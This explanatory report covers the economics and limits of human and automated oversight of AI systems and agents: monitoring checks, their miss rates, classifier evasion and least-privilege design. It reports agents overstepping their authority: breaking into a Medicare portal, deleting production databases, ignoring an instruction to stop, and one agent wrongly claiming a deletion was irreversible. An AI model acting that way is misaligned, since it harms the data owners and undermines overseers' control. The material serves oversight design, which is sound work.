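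Saketos and colleagues include the delay caused by the queue for human review in the cost of a referral. Their rule sends a doubtful case to a person when the queue is short but keeps the system's answer when the queue is long. In their simulations, allowing for the queue made no difference when reviewers finished each case before the next arrived, but it greatly reduced costs when reviewers were slower.

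Under such a rule, a case that would be reviewed on a quiet morning may not be on a busy afternoon. Once the queue in their model is full, every answer goes out unreviewed. A bank might prefer to hold large payments until a reviewer is free, and it should decide whether to do so before the queue fills up.

Reviewers may also respond to a backlog by taking less care, so referring more cases can mean catching fewer errors. Suppose the riskiest 100 cases of the day contain ten errors and the next 50 contain one. A team that reviews the first 100 carefully and catches 70 per cent of the errors finds seven. If it rushes through all 150 and catches half, it finds five or six.

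Tiredness has a similar effect. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day instead of the usual 50. The paper's trained referral rule accounts for how many cases the person has already handled, and it was more accurate than rules that don't. However, the reviewers were simulated, with accuracy that rose and then fell along a set curve. An organisation would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire.

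#### How much review is enough?

Azevedo calculates the minimum share of outputs that people must review to reach a quality target. If the system is right in a share *a* of cases and the target is *t*, the share reviewed must be at least

(*t* − *a*)/[(1 − *a*)*q*].

In his example, the system is right 55 per cent of the time, the target is 80 per cent and reviewers catch 65 per cent of the errors they see, so they must review at least 85 per cent of the outputs. Reviewers who caught less than about 56 per cent of errors would miss the target even if they reviewed every output. Similarly, 0.6 per cent of the invoice company's invoices go out wrong even when the clerk checks them all, so no referral rule will get 99.5 per cent of them right.

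This is a useful first check on whether a plan is feasible, but its assumptions matter:

- **Reviewed cases are no riskier than the rest.** This makes the formula too pessimistic about a good referral rule. If the riskiest 60 per cent of outputs contain 90 per cent of the errors, reviewing only those raises quality to 81 per cent.
- **The catch rate doesn't depend on workload.** This makes the formula too optimistic about an overstretched team. If reviewing 85 per cent of outputs lowers the catch rate from 65 to 50 per cent, quality reaches only 74 per cent. If the catch rate falls in proportion to the number of extra reviews, those reviews add nothing.
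- **Reviewers never spoil a correct output.** If they spoil 2 per cent of the correct outputs they review, quality in the original example falls to about 79 per cent, just below the target.

Azevedo acknowledges the fixed catch rate and says that his tests are synthetic. His simulations match his formulas closely, but both use the same assumptions, so the match is weak evidence about real workplaces.

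### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for selective review comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether AI could identify which scans need two readers.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scans scoring 8 or more, they first read the image unaided and then looked at the software's marks on suspicious areas (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

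| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of readings fell by 44 per cent, while the cancer detection rate rose by 29 per cent. False positives did not rise significantly. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. This is mainly a worry for low-grade, non-invasive cancers, and the study found no increase in those.

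The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed that AI-supported screening does not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, which was its aim, but it did not show that AI reduces them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

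The cancers were concentrated in the scans with high risk scores. In Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7 per cent of scans that scored 10 contained 85 per cent of the 244 cancers found at screening. The 76 per cent that scored 7 or less contained only six.

The trial doesn't support leaving those low-scoring scans unread. A radiologist read every scan, so it tested only whether one reader could replace two. The figure of six also counts only cancers that screening found. In earlier studies of the same software, scans scoring 10 included 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening but only 45 per cent of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version did better on the cancers found at screening but no better on interval cancers. Some interval cancers are invisible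 on the earlier scan, so no score could catch them all. Still, an improvement in how well a score predicts what reviewers will find may not extend to what they will miss.

The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from referral, because the same software marked suspicious areas and no group had the risk scores without the marks. A company that copies only the referral rule therefore shouldn't expect to find 29 per cent more errors.

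Other organisations could copy some of the precautions. The 342 scans that the software failed to process went to standard double reading, so a fault led to more human review. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience were allowed to read a scan alone.

Conditions are less favourable in most other tasks. Missed cancers are usually found later and recorded in a cancer registry, but a wrong invoice may never be noticed unless someone samples it. A fraudster could also learn which payments go through without review, whereas tumours don't adapt to the referral rule.

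The trial covered only one screening round, a limitation that AJMC, a US healthcare publication, also notes. In the interim analysis, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 low-scoring scans they read. A single round cannot show how carefully they will read such scans after several years.

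## What can automated monitoring detect, and what does it cost?

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every scan, however low its score. No organisation could have people check everything done by AI agents that take a million actions a day. Software has to monitor the agents, and people see only what it sends them.

Automated monitoring has four steps. Software records what an agent does, such as the commands it runs and the data it reads or changes. A rule or a model then scores the record. A high score raises an alert, which goes to a person, to another program or back to the agent. The recipient then stops the agent or lets it continue. Monitoring fails if any of these steps fails. For example, software cannot score an action that nobody logged, and an alert is of little use to someone who cannot suspend the agent.

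How much harm the chain can prevent depends on when it acts. A check before an action can stop it, but an alert during the work comes after the action has run and can only limit the damage. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Later analysis of the records comes too late to stop the action or limit its damage, but it can reveal patterns that no single action shows, such as *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs or results.

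Drift takes time to detect. Suppose a check normally blocks about 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions a day, and the number of blocks doubles. An analyst who sees 10 blocks in one day can't conclude much, because even at the old rate, chance would produce 10 or more about once a month. Over a week, the expected count rises from 35 to 70, which is too big a jump to be chance. The analyst still has to find out whether the agent has got worse or its work has changed.

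Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to write *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the US standards agency NIST. They distinguish six kinds of monitoring, which check whether a system still works as intended, runs consistently, is clear to its users, resists attack, follows the rules and benefits people at large. They conclude that validated methods and even a common terminology are at an early stage. Their evidence is mostly practitioners' accounts, not measured detection rates. Anthropic has published detection rates for auto mode, the check that replaced permission prompts as the default in Claude Code.

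### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers of action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, unless the user's rule is broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
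3. Everything else goes to a model that acts as the check, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

Auto mode therefore does not protect against bad code, because an agent can write a serious bug into the project and the check will never receive it.

For actions in the third tier, the check receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the check to approve something dangerous. A model's written reasoning is also not a reliable account of what produced its actions. Anthropic also removes the files and web pages that the agent has read, since they may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it looks like an attempt to take control.

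The check doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so it lacks some useful information. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, for example, the check cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job or made up its number. But in tests, the check caught less overreach when it received the explanations and material too. By August, Anthropic was instead supplying selected facts that don't depend on the agent's own description of what it is doing, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

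The check applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security or skipping review on shared systems. It also tests whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter standard than whether the action would help. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

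The automated check examines an agent's script more closely than a person would when looking at an ordinary prompt. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates the script's contents as well as its file name. The check also reviews the handover when one agent gives a task to another. Without that review, the second agent would treat the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, and everything it did would look authorised.

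After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. If no user is present at that point, the program ends.

### What the check misses

The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the same action again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic measured the error rates after each stage.

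| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. The sample also includes only overreach that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching.

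In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

Missed actions matter more if an agent keeps trying. Suppose it responds to each block with another equally dangerous action, and the check has an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is then 43 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because similar attempts tend to be caught or missed together, but stopping an agent only after three blocks still gives it several chances to get a dangerous action through.

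Later tests gave better figures. The check blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the August experiment with paid testers. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12 per cent at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. Each test used a different kind of action, so the rise from 83 to 93 per cent doesn't show steady progress. The August commands were plainly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving.

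### The flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those under manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those under auto mode. The rates for the two modes differed at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, not of all sessions, which alone could create a gap. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each type, with serious harm in 63 of each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto-mode sessions, including every harmful one, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of either type it flagged.

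The two groups of users may also have done different work. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so users who followed this advice would have put more of the dangerous work in the manual group.

Under "manual approval", some commands could still run without a person approving them. About 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run programs in a language such as Python without asking, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these rules. Part of its advantage may come from suspending them, which Anthropic could also have done under manual approval.

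Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and it selected the sessions and designed the severity scale. A study that randomly assigned new users to one mode or the other and used outside graders would give much stronger evidence.

### When nearly every alert is false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Let *h* be the share of actions that are harmful, *q* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is

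*hq*/[*hq* + (1 − *h*)*f*].

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A check that catches 89 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones would raise 89 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only one alert in 57 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, it would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

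The same calculation shows why auto mode needs its slower stage, although that stage lets more harmful actions through.

| Check | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 89 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Auto mode's fast filter alone | 93 | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages of auto mode | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |

At two minutes each, reviewing the roughly 5,090 alerts in the example would take about 170 hours of work a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. If each review costs $3 and reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the real alerts, the company pays about $245 for each harmful action stopped. That is a low price for preventing the loss of a customer database but a high one for preventing the loss of a draft. Reviewers may recognise fewer than 70 per cent, because they would see 56 false alarms for every real one. Srikumar and Nguyen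 point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones.

Auto mode largely avoids taking up people's time because it sends its alerts back to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt instead of two minutes of human review. False alarms still add up over long sessions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block.

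At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

### How a two-stage check saves computing power

A model that checks another model's work also uses computing power. If every case costs *c*₁ at the first stage, and a share *s* goes on to a second stage costing *c*₂, the average cost is

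*c*₁ + *sc*₂.

The best cost figures come from Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers". They screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rather than monitoring agents' actions, but the economics are similar. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the original version increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the newest adds about 1 per cent.

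*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in between. The earlier system checked the user's request and the model's answer separately, and attackers got past it by disguising answers to look harmless without the request. Checking both together made the system harder to fool but required 50 per cent more computation. The researchers then put a smaller model in front, which passed on only suspicious conversations. Finally, they replaced the smaller model with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while it writes.

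| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer checked separately | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Request and answer checked together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The cost formula explains most of the saving in the last step. The small model cost about a third as much as the full check and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. Taking the full check as 1, the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small model accounted for three-quarters of that. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, so the average cost is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. The earlier savings came only partly from using two stages. A newer classifier and more efficient software had already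 cut the cost of the full check by two-thirds.

Companies that use someone else's model usually can't copy the probe, because it needs access to the model's internal computations. If they use a small separate model as the first stage instead, the same calculation gives a saving of a little over half, compared with about 95 per cent for the probe. The first stage also limits what the whole system can catch, because the more capable model never receives the cases that the first stage passes as harmless.

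The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings. Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 comes from an earlier study. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the earlier system refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the fall was about a third. The version with a small model in front refused even less than the final one. The final system's low rate of weaknesses is based on one found in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, testers would still have found one or none almost half the time.

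### Do layers add up?

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, not 6, and the combined catch rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.136)(1 − 0.890) = 90.5 per cent.

These combined rates are calculated from counts that Anthropic published, but Anthropic did not report the rates itself. They suggest that testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers blocked 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Perhaps some commands looked less dangerous than others.

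Such overlap would matter more with better supervisors. A supervisor who catches 60 per cent of dangerous commands would raise the combined rate to 95.6 per cent if their misses were independent of the check's. If their misses overlapped with the check's as much as the testers' did, the combined rate would be only about 91.5 per cent. Even that may be optimistic, because the testers didn't work alongside the check, and people who know that software is also checking may pay less attention.

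Checks that work in different ways overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their probe and two models ranked about 7,000 attempted attacks. The probe's rankings agreed less with the larger model's than the smaller model's did, and combining the probe with the larger model stopped more attacks than combining the two models. They chose the best mix for each pair on the same attacks they used to test it, which makes the results look better than they should, but a plain average of the probe and the larger model did nearly as well.

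Auto mode also combines two different defences against planted instructions. One program scans what the agent reads, and another checks what it does. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the extra defences had almost nothing left to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. A similar check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 19 to 5.8 per cent.

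### Keeping records that someone can use

Alerts and later analysis both depend on records, which can be expensive to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities, fetch their credit histories and flag possible breaches of the rules. They argue that recording every model call, tool call and exchange between agents would cost too much to be practical, though they don't estimate the cost. They recommend recording selectively and monitoring high-stakes uses more closely than uses such as summarising meetings.

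Sampling is one way to record less. Network engineers may log only one in every 1,000 packets, which is enough to show changes in traffic. But a log of one in every 1,000 agent actions would miss any given harmful action 99.9 per cent of the time. The bank could sample its agents' searches and keep a complete record of payments, deletions and outgoing messages.

Complete records create a privacy problem, because the bank's log could become a second copy of its customers' identity documents and credit histories. Srikumar and Nguyen want rules set from the start on what goes into a log, who may read it and how long it is kept. Deleting records quickly protects customers, but it destroys the evidence of any incident that takes months to discover.

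Even a bank that keeps everything on its own servers may lack some of the relevant records, because the model's supplier and the credit agency hold them. Rao and colleagues say two of the main obstacles to monitoring are logging across scattered infrastructure and a lack of information sharing. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format that records which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. Without a common format, investigators have to match records from different companies by hand.

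Reviewing records later is also expensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company began searching its past records for similar incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using AI models on about 7,000 specialised processors to review about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

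### The Medicare portal

One of those organisations was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

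| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |

The known damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. But OpenAI didn't know that in June, and an agent that had copied patient records could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

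OpenAI must have had a record of the breach, because its later review found it, but no alert led anyone to stop the agent in June. OpenAI found the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to look. It then sent its warning to an address for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, and those refusals might have served as an early signal. Auto mode's limit of three blocks would not necessarily have helped, because it counts only the check's own blocks, not refusals by outside websites.

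Services Australia did not detect the breach, although it had its own records. Its staff later searched those records to confirm that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company now notifies those affected immediately and will add monitoring while it trains new models. Immediate notification would have removed about 29 of the 83 days between the breach and the email. The other 54 or so passed before OpenAI found the breach in its own records.

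## How can the authority given to an AI system be limited?

Monitoring can miss a harmful action or report it weeks late. Limits on authority don't depend on anyone noticing the action. For example, an agent with no access to a database cannot delete it.

The most dependable limits on an AI system's authority are those on its tools and environment, because a mistake by the model doesn't undo them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and guardrails it runs under, its tools, and its environment, which includes the files and systems it can access. A login that doesn't open the live database works even if the model disregards every instruction. The instruction "Do not touch the live database" is easy to confuse with such a limit, but it is text that the model receives along with everything else and may fail to follow.

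The basic limit is *least privilege*, which means giving a program or user only the access that the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it as a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even when no one means harm.

### An agent that pays invoices

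Suppose the invoice company now wants an agent to pay its suppliers as well as read their invoices. The company pays 500 invoices every working day, averaging $1,000 each, and keeps $10 million in its main bank account. These figures and the limits below are invented.

The easiest set-up is to let the agent use the finance manager's login, but the agent could then lose the whole $10 million and delete the accounting records. Many programmers give coding agents their own access in the same way, without having chosen to. The Japanese trade publication @IT points out that these agents run with their user's file permissions and inherit the user's passwords and access to live databases.

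**Least privilege** means giving the agent its own login, which can read supplier records and make payments from a separate account but cannot borrow money, change the payroll or delete records. Every Monday the company moves a week's payments, $2.5 million, into that account, so the agent can lose no more than that.

**An isolated environment** limits the agent to the systems it needs. Before going live, the agent works on copies of old invoices with a fake bank connection. Afterwards, its computer connects only to the supplier records and the bank's payment service. This doesn't reduce the $2.5 million, but it stops the figure from rising again, because on an ordinary office network the agent might find the finance manager's password in a forgotten file and regain access to the main account.

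**Spending caps** work best if the bank enforces them. The company sets caps of $10,000 per payment and $600,000 per day. The daily cap doesn't yet lower the largest possible loss, because the agent could still empty the account in five days if nobody checks it until the following Monday.

**Credentials that expire** solve that problem. The agent's login stops working every evening, and a clerk renews it only after comparing the day's payments with the invoices due. A faulty agent can then operate for only one day instead of five, and can lose at most $600,000. Expiry also makes a stolen login useless by the next morning.

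**Separation of duties** means no single person or program can complete a risky transaction alone. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar arrangement, like a lock that needs two keys. Here the agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list, and only a clerk can add a supplier or change a bank account number. The agent could still pay $600,000 by mistake, but only to firms the company knows. If those firms return 90 per cent of it, the company loses $60,000. A dishonest supplier wouldn't return anything, so the company might also cap what each supplier can receive in a day.

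**Reversible actions** give people time to correct a mistake. If the bank holds every payment overnight, the clerk can cancel the wrong ones before any money leaves. The company also copies its accounting records every night and stores the copy with another provider, under a login that the agent doesn't have. Even if the limits failed and the agent destroyed the originals, the company would lose only a day's entries.

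**A stop mechanism** ends the agent's access at once, for example by cancelling its login at the bank. Typing "stop" only gives the agent another instruction, which it may not follow. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes how the Meta safety researcher Summer Yue connected an agent to her email in February 2026. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages, and continued after she told it to stop.

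A stop mechanism also has to work before the harm is done. The agent could make 60 payments of $10,000 within a minute, before any clerk noticed. An hourly cap of $100,000 allows normal business and gives the clerk time to act. If the clerk cancels the login within the hour, the payments total at most $100,000 and the loss is at most $10,000.

| Limits in place | Largest loss of money |
|---|---|
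| None: the agent uses the finance manager's login | $10,000,000 |
| Its own login and a separate account | $2,500,000 |
| The same, with a daily cap | $2,500,000 |
| The same, with a login that expires every evening | $600,000 |
| The same, paying only approved suppliers, who return 90% | $60,000 |
| The same, with an hourly cap and a stop within the hour | $10,000 |

The smaller figures depend more on how people behave. The separate account never holds more than $2.5 million, whatever anyone does, but the $10,000 figure is right only if the suppliers are honest and the clerk is alert. With less money at stake, the company may also need to check fewer individual payments.

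### Three deletions

In three widely reported incidents, agents destroyed data because one or more of these limits was missing.

**PocketOS.** PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's *staging* environment, a version of the service for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that the agent had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to the live database.

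Crane published his account about 30 hours later, when he had only a three-month-old backup and didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest. He had spent the day helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side. Railway offered tokens restricted to one project or one environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make it obvious which to choose. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data.

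The two accounts agree on the limits that mattered most. The token could do far more than its job required, and a deletion requested by a program took effect at once, while customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the loss, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Railway has since added the delay to deletions requested by programs. The off-site backups eventually helped, but PocketOS couldn't restore them itself, and for more than a day Crane didn't know whether he would get his data back.

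In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by the software company Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a database containing records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program, and after receiving eleven warnings in capital letters.

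An isolated environment would have limited the agent, but Replit used the same database for development and for the live app, which SaaStr says it hadn't realised. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, this was a demonstration app, but it contained real data. The agent claimed that the deletion was irreversible, but SaaStr recovered the data using Replit's rollback feature, which The Stack found described in the company's introductory documentation.

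Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the two databases "to prevent this categorically". Replit now keeps the editor on a development database and the published app on another. SaaStr welcomed the change but complained that it still couldn't enforce a code freeze. Enforcing a freeze would need a separate limit, such as removing the agent's permission to change files until the freeze ends.

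The third incident, reported in September 2026, is less certain because the developer's original Reddit post has been deleted. TechRadar reports that the developer told an agent to repair a test copy of some files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the old test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the earlier versions of the files stored in Git, and there was no backup on another computer.

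The developer wrongly believed the test copy was isolated. Running the agent under an account that could only read the live files would have prevented the deletion, even though the agent had misunderstood the junctions. A backup on another computer would have let the developer restore the files.

All three users had given written instructions that should have prevented the damage. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". One deletion took nine seconds, so a watching supervisor would hardly have had time to intervene, but a token without permission to delete the database would have prevented the deletion. These incidents don't show how often agents with broad access cause damage, since people rarely write about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

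### Matching authority to the task

Applying every limit to every task would be wasteful. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests setting an agent's authority task by task. It lists eleven characteristics of a task. The three that matter most here are criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility, and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result).

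An agent can have standing permission for routine tasks with low stakes and reversible effects. For high-stakes tasks, it receives permission only when needed and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. One reason for limiting permission this way is the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate access. For example, a supplier could hide text in an invoice telling the agent to pay another account. If the agent has permission to pay only today's batch of approved invoices, the supplier gains very little from the trick.

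If a failed step can be undone, the system may automatically reassign it to another agent. If the step is irreversible and the stakes are high, the system must stop or refer the problem to a person.

If a task is hard to verify, the framework breaks it into smaller parts until each has a result that someone can check. For example, a company might ask an agent to match each invoice with a delivery record and list the differences, instead of telling it to "settle this month's accounts". This won't catch every mistake, because the whole can be wrong even when every part is correct. Every payment might match an invoice even though the supplier has billed the same delivery twice.

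The invoice company might apply the framework like this:

| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Easy to verify? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice in the accounts | Low | Yes | Yes, from the invoice | Standing permission |
| Pay an approved supplier | Up to $10,000 | Usually | Yes, from the delivery record | Permission for one day's batch |
| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments | Not once the money has gone | Only by contacting the supplier | A clerk must approve |
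| Decide whether to drop a supplier | High | Partly | No | The agent may only advise |

The limits can also depend on an agent's record. Tomašev and colleagues propose low transaction caps and compulsory oversight for agents with a poor or short record, and more freedom for those with a good one. They acknowledge that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal and reports no tests. It doesn't define how critical a task must be to count as high-stakes, so two companies could follow it and give the same agent very different powers. It also requires features that current software standards lack. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, gives an agent full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to allow reading but not writing. AP2, a standard for payments by agents, lets a user sign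 a mandate that caps what an agent may spend, but cannot check before payment that the agent has done the work.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, simple, low-stakes tasks, the framework's negotiation and verification might take more effort than the task is worth, so such tasks should be exempt.

### Responsibility along a chain of agents

Agents increasingly give parts of their work to other agents. Suppose the invoice company's agent hires an agent from a firm called Match to compare invoices with deliveries, and Match's agent hires one from a firm called Scan to read the delivery notes.

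Under the framework, each agent passes on less authority than it has. The company's agent can make payments, but it gives Match's agent permission only to read this month's invoices and delivery notes. Match's agent then gives Scan's agent access only to the notes. An attacker who takes control of Scan's agent can steal or falsify the notes but cannot send money or read the invoices.

Agents may also grant too much access. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt. Tomašev and colleagues propose *meta-permissions*, which limit the permissions that an agent can give to others.

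Responsibility moves back up the chain. If Scan's agent misreads a note and the company overpays by $10,000, the company claims the money from Match, which is liable even though its subcontractor made the mistake. Match then claims the money from Scan. The company has no contract with Scan and may not be able to inspect its work, so it relies on signed reports. It checks Match's own work, then whether Match verified what Scan delivered.

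Nobody can expect the original user to follow every step in a long chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, agreed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human user to renew its authority.

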